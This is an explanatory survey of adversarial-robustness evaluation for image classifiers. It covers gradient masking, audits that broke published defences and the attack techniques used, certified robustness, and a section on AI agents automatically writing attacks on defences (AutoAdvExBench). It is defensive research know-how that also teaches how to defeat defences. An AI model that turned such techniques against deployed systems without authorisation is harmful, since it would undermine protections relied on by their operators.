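One sign of a false high score is that a one-step attack such as FGSM fools the network more often than a many-step attack such as PGD. PGD can reach any image that FGSM can, so if it does worse, it is stuck or contains a bug. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss for a single image at each step and trying smaller steps if the loss does not improve steadily. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds a large difference between the results of two reasonable one-step attacks as a related sign. If the gradient pointed in a useful direction, both should do about equally well.

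The second sign of a false score is a black-box attack that fools the classifier more often than a white-box attack does. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box gradient attack that does worse must be missing adversarial examples. When Buckman and colleagues combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training, the classifier labeled 80% of images correctly under their white-box attack, but only 67% when the adversarial examples were built on another network. Their own results therefore showed that 80% was too high, and BPDA later lowered the figure to 30%.

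A defence can pass this test just because the black-box attack was weak. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. The substitute network should be as similar to the target as possible, with the same training data, and the attack should produce images that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. Most attacks that query the target without using gradients do poorly against defences that use randomness, and those that need the network's scores fail if the defence hides or coarsely rounds them.

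The third sign of a false score is accuracy that stays above zero when the attack budget is unlimited. An attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so any remaining accuracy means the attack failed. The score is then wrong at large budgets and probably at small ones too. Accuracy that does fall to zero is only weak evidence that the score is right, because even a poor attack may succeed once its changes are large enough to wipe out the picture.

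The fourth is a random search that succeeds where a gradient-based attack fails. In the rounding example, one in eight random changes moves x above 0.55, while PGD stays at its starting value of 0.52. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. A search that finds nothing is not evidence of robustness, because random changes to thousands of pixel values mostly cancel out.

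Random search can also appear to succeed because the classifier makes random errors. Tramèr and colleagues tried it on a classifier by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma that makes random choices as it runs. After a few thousand trials per image, accuracy on MNIST had fallen below 50%. But the classifier also mislabelled unaltered images 5–10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, submitting the same unaltered image 50 times gives at least one error 92% of the time, so most of the search's apparent successes were random errors. An attack that produced images that reliably fooled the classifier then reduced accuracy to below 5%.

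The fifth is a score that keeps falling as the attack takes more steps. Pang and colleagues had trained a group of networks to disagree with one another about the wrong categories, and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. They had used only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
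| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three starts per image | 7% |
| Followed by a different attack, which starts from a badly altered image and moves back towards the original | 5% |
| Different attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Going beyond 250 steps made no difference, so an evaluator who checked only the number of steps would have settled on 10%, when the true figure was zero.

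Carlini and colleagues call their full checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". A worthless defence might pass every check, and some of the strongest defences had not been put through all of them. The researchers also recommend testing the attack itself. If a defence uses randomness, the evaluator can fix the random choices and attack again. If it adds several components to an ordinary network, the evaluator can remove the protective ones. An attack that still fails is probably broken, because it cannot fool even a network with no real protection.

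### The audits of 2018 and 2020

Most of these checks come from attempts to break published defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces these attempts back to Carlini and Wagner, who evaded ten proposed detectors of adversarial examples.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each was claimed, without proof, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven of the defences masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially, with an attack that succeeded on 45% of images. The table lists four of the seven.

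| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as dropping and restoring pixels | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that did not mask gradients, the method of Mądry and colleagues and cascade adversarial training, were both forms of adversarial training. Cascade adversarial training was a poor defence. Its reported accuracy under attack was only 16% at a budget of 0.015, where the Mądry method scored over 70%. That figure held up because the designers had already tested the defence with a strong attack.

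Adding thermometer encoding to the Mądry method of adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack from about 47% to 30%. The network had trained against an attack that could not handle the encoding, so it never learned to resist the changes that BPDA found.

By 2020, nearly all papers proposing defences included an adaptive attack, one designed for the defence under test. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from three leading conferences to see whether this had solved the problem. They found stronger attacks against all 13, and the teams behind 12 of them confirmed the results. The table shows five of the defences, all tested on CIFAR-10.

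| Defence | Budget | Earlier attack | New attack | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaged the slope over 20,000 nearby points at each step |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% | Removed numerically unstable steps |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% | Included the defence's random blending in the attack |
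| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% | Averaged the gradient over 40 random choices |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% | Targeted each wrong category in turn |

K-winners-take-all, the Xiao defence, keeps each layer's largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch on a different set of outputs and make the loss jump. Mixup inference blends the image with other images before classifying it. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. Asymmetrical adversarial training gives each category its own detector.

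The last three defenses kept a fair amount of accuracy, but little or none of it came from the new ideas. The network behind Mixup inference scored 42.5% without the blending, nearly the same as with it. ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training both scored lower than ordinary adversarial training.

The corrected figures may still be too high, and Tramèr and colleagues accept that without a proof they are only upper bounds. For asymmetrical adversarial training, using 200 steps and ten starts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, which is some reason to think that the attack was close to its limit.

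### A false 57%, step by step

The error-correcting defence, by Verma and Swami, shows how an evaluator can get from a suspiciously high score to a better attack. It gives each of the ten categories a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and trains a separate network to predict each digit. It then picks the category whose codeword is closest to the predicted digits. If the codewords for "cat" and "dog" differ in six places, one or two wrong digits will not cause it to classify a cat as a dog. Verma and Swami hoped that an attacker would struggle to fool several networks at once.

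Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Accuracy fell as the budget grew, which they took as evidence against gradient masking, but it was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. At that budget the attacker can turn every image grey, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. Most of the 40% had to be an error, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected the figure at 0.031 was wrong for the same reason.

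They looked for the cause in the code. Each network's output went through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The program took the logarithm of the result, applied softmax, and took another logarithm to calculate the cross-entropy loss. These steps together are very sensitive to rounding. For example, if the output is 20, a program using 32-bit numbers stores the sigmoid as exactly 1 and calculates a slope of zero, even though lowering the output far enough would change the predicted digit.

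Tramèr and colleagues attacked a simplified version of the defence, removing the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replacing cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner margin loss. An attacker may simplify a defence like this while searching for adversarial images, as long as the images found also fool the original. Their attack reduced accuracy to below 20%.

They then targeted each of the nine wrong categories, ran each attack from five random starts, and kept any adversarial example that appeared during the 100 steps. This brought accuracy below 5%. These techniques were already well known, but the original evaluation had not explained the impossible 40%.

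### Purification and TRADES

Newer defences follow the same pattern. Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to an image, then cleans it with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise) before classification. The process is both long and random, and each property can cause gradient masking. *Auto-ART* describes work by Kassis and colleagues (2025), who found that earlier evaluations had calculated the gradient through the diffusion model incorrectly and had often tested each altered image with only one random run. With correct gradients and enough runs, the measured robustness collapsed, even for versions that purify an image several times and take a majority vote.

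A single run can miss a weakness. If an altered image fools the classifier on 30% of random runs, a single test will count the classifier as robust to that image 70% of the time. An attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. *Auto-ART* recommends at least 50 runs.

TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues, is a well-established variant of adversarial training. Its loss has one term for accuracy on clean images and another that penalises changes in the network's output under attack. The trained network has no rounding step and classifies without randomness. *Auto-ART* reports a finding by Li and colleagues (2025) that TRADES can still mask gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight given to the second term. They also found that adding random noise during training can help prevent this. Two networks trained with TRADES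 may therefore need different attacks, and a good result for one does not show that the other is robust.

### Dummy classes and the wrong goal

An attack can also fail when its gradients are accurate. In 2024 Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that gives a ten-category classifier 20 outputs, one real and one "dummy" output for each category. Training steers altered cat images towards "dummy cat", and the program converts that answer back to "cat".

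Suppose an unaltered image scores 6 for cat, 3 for dummy cat and 2 for dog. A standard attack tries to raise any other output above cat, and dummy cat is the easiest to raise. It might change the scores to 2, 7 and 3. This meets the attack's criterion for success, but the final label is still "cat". To change the label, the attack has to raise dog, or some other wrong category, above both cat and dummy cat.

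Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack with that goal. Its loss combines the loss for the correct category y with the loss for the dummy of y:

$$L=\alpha L_{y}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{dummy}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c(z_y-z_{\text{dummy}})}}$$

Here z is an output's score, and c controls how sharply the attack switches between lowering cat and lowering dummy cat. The attack concentrates on whichever score is higher without ignoring the other. For example, with c = 2 and a lead of one point, it gives 88% of the weight to lowering the higher score and 12% to lowering the other.

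The next table gives the accuracy left by each attack at 8/255. Consistency, like MART, is a variant of adversarial training.

| Training combined with dummy classes | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 62.71% | 73.03% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 57.81% | 58.23% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
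| Consistency, CIFAR-10 | 63.80% | 74.90% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-100 | 29.56% | 48.60% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |

AutoAttack overstated the first network's robust accuracy by at least 29 percentage points, and DAWA brought the accuracy below AutoAttack's figure within three steps. The corrected accuracy is also well below the 44.0% that AutoAttack measured for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, although the two networks have different architectures.

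The results of the ordinary attacks hinted that the scores were false. Tramèr and colleagues say that PGD's results normally differ by only a few points between cross-entropy and a margin loss. On two of the three CIFAR-10 networks, the result of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a margin loss, was more than ten points above the PGD result. A margin loss compares the correct category's score with its strongest rival's. In these networks that rival is often the dummy, so attacks that use a margin loss may be especially easy to divert.

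### Why a fixed suite cannot replace an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Dummy classes, for example, stop AutoAttack without making the classifier robust. Designers who keep adjusting a defence until it scores well on a fixed test may exploit a weakness in the test without intending to.

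AutoAttack had mixed results on the 2020 defences. Croce and Hein had tested it on four of the 13. On two of these, it succeeded only partially, while the adaptive attacks broke the defence completely. It could not be applied directly to many of the others, such as those that reject suspicious images instead of labelling them. Even on defences that suit it, AutoAttack may not find the lowest score. *Auto-ART* cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better on 16 of 20 defended networks. Their attack addresses a form of masking in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the other and misdirects the attack.

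An adaptive attack is harder to turn into a standard test because its strength depends on who designs it. The paper on Mixup inference included one, but it ran several ordinary attacks on each image and averaged the resulting images, when it should have averaged the gradient at each step. This attack left about 57% of labels correct, not much lower than the 63.4% left by an attack that ignored the defence. The evaluation would still have satisfied a rule that every paper must include an adaptive attack.

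Evaluators also have no natural point at which to stop trying attacks. Athalye and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's computation, since making an attack ten times slower does not make a classifier more robust. An adaptive attack may fail because the defence is robust or because the attack is poor. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying any new attack on a defence already known to be broken, which can at least expose an attack that never works.

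For randomised defences, evaluators must also agree on what counts as a successful attack. In some tests, Athalye and colleagues required the classifier to be wrong ten times out of ten. Counting one error in ten as a success would give a lower robust accuracy for the same defence and images. For detectors, accuracy under attack also depends on how many unaltered images the detector may reject. The 37% for asymmetrical adversarial training assumes that the detector wrongly rejects 5% of unaltered images.

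Much of the work of checking a high score is ordinary software work. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one tested earlier ones.

### Adaptive attacks by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively. They had in mind fixed programs such as AutoAttack, whereas an AI agent can read a defence's code, then write, run and revise an attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could do this.

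They started with 211 papers that described defences and provided code. After a few hours of work on each, they could run the defences from only 46 papers, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a Google course that re-implements published ideas in readable code. The agent received 1,000 images and the usual ℓ∞ budget. A defence counted as broken if the agent reduced its accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images, which is a looser standard than finding the lowest possible score.

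With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences but far fewer of the 51 real implementations (nine according to a figure in the paper, six according to the text). With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent broke 13 of the simplified defences and 11 of the real ones.

The agent worked through four tasks, and the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show where it got stuck on the real implementations.

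| Task | Completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get its output | 31 |
| Make the whole defence differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a working PGD attack | 11 |

Twenty defences stopped the agent before it had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 that used an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. Masked gradients were also an obstacle. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never worked out how to fix it.

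The July 2025 version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues) includes a newer model, Claude Opus 4, which broke 79% of the simplified defences and 30% of the real ones. Combining several agents raised these rates to 87% and 37%. The best result on the real defences had risen from 21% to 37% in a few months, though part of the gain came from combining agents.

These scores come from 2025 agents, and later models are much better at the kind of long programming tasks that stopped them. There is evidence that agents can invent attacks as well as apply known ones. *Claudini* (2026) reports that a team of AI research agents developed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Image defences are a different target, but an agent attacking them gets the same clear feedback, since it can measure after every attempt whether accuracy has fallen.

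## What surviving the attacks does not establish

Suppose a classifier keeps 55% robust accuracy after AutoAttack, an adaptive attack and every check for gradient masking. A stronger attack could still lower that figure, and it may not hold for other kinds of change or other images. The altered images may also no longer fit their original labels.

### Could a stronger attack succeed?

An attack can prove that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack does not prove that the image is robust. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget makes the classifier mislabel the image. An image without a certificate may still be robust.

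Suppose an attack leaves 550 of 1,000 test images correctly classified. Robust accuracy on these 1,000 images is then at most 55%. If a verification program proves that 400 of those 550 are robust, certified accuracy is 40%, and robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%. The other 150 images are undecided. A better attack could lower the upper bound and a better proof method could raise the lower bound, but neither would reduce the sampling error from testing only 1,000 images.

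Exact verification leaves no image undecided, given enough time. Once a program fixes whether each ReLU outputs zero or passes its input through, the network is linear and its worst case is easy to find. But just 30 ReLUs that could be in either state give more than a billion combinations. Good programs rule out many combinations at once, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (neuron outputs).

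Conservative methods are faster but may fail to certify a robust image. One such method, interval arithmetic, starts with the range of values the attacker can give each pixel. It then computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer, and finally for the margin, which is the correct category's score minus the highest score among the other categories. If the whole margin range is above zero, the method certifies the image.

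The ranges can be much too wide. Suppose a network has a single input x, which the attacker can set anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and its margin is

$$\text{margin}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+0.1$$

The first two terms always cancel, so the true margin is 0.1 for every x and no attack can succeed. Interval arithmetic keeps only the range of each term, 0.4 to 0.6, and loses the information that both come from the same x. It therefore combines the lowest value of the first term with the highest value of the second and gets a lower bound of 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1. Certification fails because this bound is negative.

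Splitting the input range into four pieces of width 0.05 gives each piece a lower bound of 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, which is positive, so the program can certify them all. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and just halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

### Certificates from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used randomised smoothing, which works with networks of any size. It turns an existing network into a new classifier. The new classifier's label for an image is the one that the network would give most often if someone added random Gaussian noise to the image. Suppose the network gives the winning category A with probability p_A and the runner-up B with probability p_B. Then no change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the winner:

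$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the radius is 0.32.

The guarantee holds because a slight change to the image shifts all its noisy copies together, so the old and new clouds of copies still overlap. With two categories, moving the image by 0.25 can lower A's share from 90% to no less than 61%. Moving it by 0.32 can lower A's share to 50%, so A may lose.

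Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower estimate of p_A. For each image, the chance of reporting a radius within which the classifier was not robust was at most 0.1%. Sampling also limits the radius the method can certify to about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label.

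The table gives their ImageNet results, which come from 500 images and so have sampling errors of up to about four points either way.

| ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise makes larger certified radii possible but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Certification is also slow, at 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Predicting a label without certifying it can use fewer noisy copies, but the classifier has to abstain when the vote is close. With 100 copies, it abstained on 12% of unaltered images. An attacker can cause more abstentions by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied, even within the certified radius.

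### How far apart the two bounds are

Certified and attacked accuracies are comparable only at the same norm and budget. The 49% in the table is for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, while the similar 53.9% that the best ImageNet network in *Adversarial Frontiers* scored under AutoAttack is for ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. An ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over ImageNet's 150,528 input values, shifts each by about a third of one brightness level. The ℓ∞ budget allows a shift of four levels in every value, which gives an ℓ2 length of 6.1, twice the largest budget in the table.

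On the MNIST network that came with a proof, Croce and Hein found the two bounds only 0.64 percentage points apart. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found a much larger gap for their own classifier, ABS. They derived a guaranteed ℓ2 distance that averaged 0.69 per image, while the smallest successful changes their attacks found had a median length of 2.3. A mean and a median are not strictly comparable, but most of this gap is probably real, and the true distances could lie anywhere in it.

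Croce and colleagues say that certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for networks trained without certification. In RobustBench, they therefore report only upper bounds, which they think are usually much closer to the true robustness.

A certificate can also be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug. *Auto-ART* cites work by He and colleagues, who found bugs in three established verification programs. A successful attack is easier to confirm than a certificate, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered image and see the wrong label.

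### Does the score hold for other changes?

A robust accuracy applies to one norm and one budget, whether it comes from an attack or a proof. A network robust to every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.3 is also robust to every ℓ2 change of up to 0.3, because no single pixel can change by more than the ℓ2 length of the whole change. This guarantee does not extend to larger ℓ2 changes. For example, an ℓ2 change of 1.5 can turn two black pixels white, while the ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel to a change of 0.3.

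Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Schott and colleagues tested it against changes measured in three norms and compared it with an undefended network and two versions of ABS. ABS learns what each digit looks like and picks the digit that best accounts for the image. The binary version first rounds each pixel to black or white. For each norm, the table gives the accuracy after all the attacks, followed by the median size of the smallest successful change.

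| Budget | Standard training | Mądry network | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0%; 0.08 | 88%; 0.34 | 8%; 0.23 | 77%; 0.44 |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 8%; 1.1 | 35%; 1.4 | 80%; 2.3 | 39%; 1.3 |
| ℓ0, 12 pixels | 19%; 9 | 0%; 4 | 78%; 22 | 82%; 36 |

The Mądry network did best on the test it had trained for. Under ℓ2, fooling it took only slightly larger changes than fooling the undefended network, and under ℓ0 it was the weakest of all. Changing four pixels was typically enough to fool it, compared with nine for the undefended network.

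Rounding offers a partial explanation. Schott and colleagues trained an ordinary network on digits rounded to black and white, and its median ℓ∞ distance was also 0.34. Rounding removes small changes to every pixel but leaves changes that flip a few pixels completely. A network can therefore score well at ℓ∞ 0.3 on MNIST without learning much about the shapes of digits.

Each new norm also requires a new search for strong attacks. Against the Mądry network, an ℓ2 version of PGD left 88% of labels correct, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, left 37% correct. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median ℓ2 distance above 5, and the Boundary Attack lowered that estimate to 1.4. The ABS figures need similar caution because ABS runs an optimisation for every image it labels, and its gradients are hard for an attacker to calculate. Schott and colleagues estimated gradients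 numerically and built an attack specifically for ABS, but they accept that better attacks may exist.

### Nine kinds of attack at twenty strengths

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) extended this comparison to 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks. It used nine types of attack: ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, colour shifts, small movements of pixels, elastic warping, two attacks based on JPEG compression, and changes limited by LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. It ran each attack at 20 strengths, giving 180 tests per network and 2,880 in all.

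Some of these tests are much harder than others, so for each attack, Dai and colleagues compare the tested network with a specialist, a small network (ResNet-18) they trained on that attack alone. The competitiveness ratio is the tested network's accuracy divided by the specialist's, times 100. If the specialist scores 50% and the tested network 30%, the ratio is 60.

The best average ratio over the 180 tests was 67.76, but no network had a ratio above 3.30 on its poorest test. Because a specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, each network's accuracy on its poorest test was at most 3.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories. These figures are also upper bounds, because Dai and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tests.

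The worst-case result depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes and on their maximum strength. The average depends on the same choices, but one extreme test affects it much less. Different networks also lead on the two measures. The network with the best average had trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes with extra data, and had a clean accuracy of 88.87%. The network with the best worst-case result had trained on LPIPS changes and had a clean accuracy of 72.47%.

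Training against more norms did not always help much. A network trained only on ℓ2 changes came second on average, with a ratio of 65.44. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist, and no network averaged more than 38.48 against elastic warping or 50.35 against small pixel movements.

Some standard ways of raising an ℓ∞ score also did not carry over. In separate experiments with LPIPS training, Dai and colleagues found that the two smaller ResNets generally had higher ratios than the two larger ones. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio, because the networks became weaker against elastic warping. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average ratio to 69.14 but left the worst-case ratio about the same.

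### Does the score hold for other images?

Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images. A deployed classifier will receive photographs taken with different cameras, in different weather or against different backgrounds, and an attacker can alter those photographs too.

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the robustness of 706 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In one set of tests, they used 23 changes of dataset, such as corrupted pictures or unfamiliar backgrounds, and then attacked the changed images. In another set, they kept the usual images but used attacks that the networks had not been trained against.

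Robust accuracy on the changed images was an almost perfectly linear function of robust accuracy on the usual test images. Croce and colleagues had found a similar correlation between CIFAR-10 and its variants, using fewer networks. A leaderboard's order should therefore stay roughly the same on new images, but its percentages may change. If, hypothetically, robust accuracy on some set of new photographs were always 0.6 times the CIFAR-10 figure, a network that scores 70% on CIFAR-10 would score 42% on the photographs, and even one with a perfect CIFAR-10 score would reach only 60%.

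Li and colleagues used their fitted lines this way to predict that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness on changed images or against unfamiliar attacks. The prediction assumes that future networks will stay on the line. But Li and colleagues report that extra data, data augmentation (training on varied versions of each image), better architectures and some kinds of regularisation already move networks above it. Some of the resulting training schemes made networks far more robust to unfamiliar attacks without reducing their robustness on the usual test.

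### Does more training data help?

If unfamiliar images are the problem, training on far more images might solve it. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 published networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet pictures with random colour changes, two families of semi-transparent geometric masks, and inserted objects. They also added existing sets of corrupted pictures and artistic renditions, then averaged the attack success rates over these six categories.

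Zimmerli and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in training images was associated with a success rate 3.16 percentage points lower. By their formula, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the rate from about 36% to 23%. But the networks trained on more data also tended to be larger. When they fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of only 0.46 points, compared with 12.53 points for a tenfold increase in model size.

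These two numbers are rough estimates, because there are only 36 networks and they also differ in architecture, training method and data quality. The most robust network, the largest version of DINOv2, had a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two SigLIP networks trained on about 155 times as many images were almost as robust. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality can matter more than quantity.

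None of these attacks uses a network's gradients or searches for the worst change to a particular image, and the size of their changes is not limited in any norm. The results are closer to an average over common corruptions than to robust accuracy. A network could do well on these attacks and still score 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Zimmerli and colleagues say that gradient attacks are needed to find out whether the trends hold under them.

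Three networks trained on geometric masks handled masks of new shapes but not masks in new colours, so the protection was partial even within one family of changes.

### Is the original label still right?

Robust accuracy counts a prediction as correct if it matches the unaltered image's label. This assumes that no change within the budget alters what the image shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that this assumption often fails at 8/255, the standard CIFAR-10 budget.

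They began by asking how far larger networks and more data could raise the score. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters (weights and biases) on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, then fitted a formula to the test loss. For a given quality of synthetic image, it has the form

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. With perfect synthetic images, this limit corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

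The formula was useful within the range of the experiments. It implied that the previous leading network was too large for its training set, so Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with less than a third as many parameters on more data. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network. Their best network, the leader of the RobustBench list, reached 73.71%.

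The 90% limit is much less certain because it lies far outside that range. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network needed. A different architecture or training method could also have a different limit.

Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of the 2,629 test images that the team's best network got wrong under AutoAttack. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the whole test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack had apparently turned them into recognisable pictures of something else. The other invalid images showed nothing clear.

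An altered horse can look like a dog without matching any existing picture of a dog. On a blurry 32-by-32 image, the change needed can be much smaller than the difference between two existing pictures with different labels. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 images with different labels differ by much more than the budget.

### What the human comparison shows

On average, the three people correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 altered images. If they had also correctly labelled the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the limit from the scaling formula. Bartoldson and colleagues take the match as evidence that invalid images cause the plateau.

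The agreement is suggestive, but the two numbers measure different things. The formula predicts how well a hypothetical network would do against attacks on itself. The people saw images designed to fool one particular network, so 90.46% is not a human robust accuracy. That figure also depends on the assumption that they would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 images. Some of the 2,629 images were hard even before the attack. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it got 632 of them wrong without any attack, and the people were only about 25 percentage points more accurate on the unaltered versions than on the altered ones.

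The 727 figure is likewise a rough estimate from a small group of people who were not independent of the research, and it applies to a very robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and colleagues that altered images fool people more often when they were made to fool a robust network. Faint, meaningless patterns can fool an undefended network, but fooling a robust one requires changing the features it responds to, and people are more likely to respond to those features too. Wrong labels may therefore matter more as scores rise.

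### Changes that the network should notice

A benchmark test can also count a wrong answer as correct. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied small changes to an image that alter its true label but not the network's answer. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but networks still label it 3.

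If the budget is too large, a robust classifier must mislabel some images. Suppose the nearest image that people would call a 5 is at distance 0.35 from a certain 3. A classifier that labels the 3 correctly and is robust at 0.4 must also label the 5 as a 3. Lowering the budget to 0.3 removes this error, but it also removes the protection against larger changes that leave the digit a 3. No single budget works if some harmless changes are larger than some meaningful ones. A distance measure that always separated the two would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

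Researchers tested this on MNIST with a program that takes a digit and finds the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. The program then moves the original towards that image as far as the budget permits. They made 100 altered digits this way for each budget and another 50 by hand, and showed them to 40 people. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

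| ℓ∞ budget | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested the altered digits on a network by Zhang and colleagues that has a certified accuracy of 87% at a perturbation size of 0.4. The network gave the original label for 96% of the 100 digits made by the program, in line with its certificate. It agreed with people's labels on only 63% of those digits and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label for some images that people would label differently.

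Adversarial training made this problem worse. On the digits whose label had changed at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time and the ℓ∞-trained Mądry network never did. Networks trained with larger budgets did worse than those trained with smaller ones, and even training with ε below 0.1 left a network more vulnerable than an undefended one. These comparisons use few images, since only about a fifth of the program's digits changed label at 0.3. Rotating and shifting the training digits helped, but networks trained with large budgets still agreed with people less often than the undefended network.

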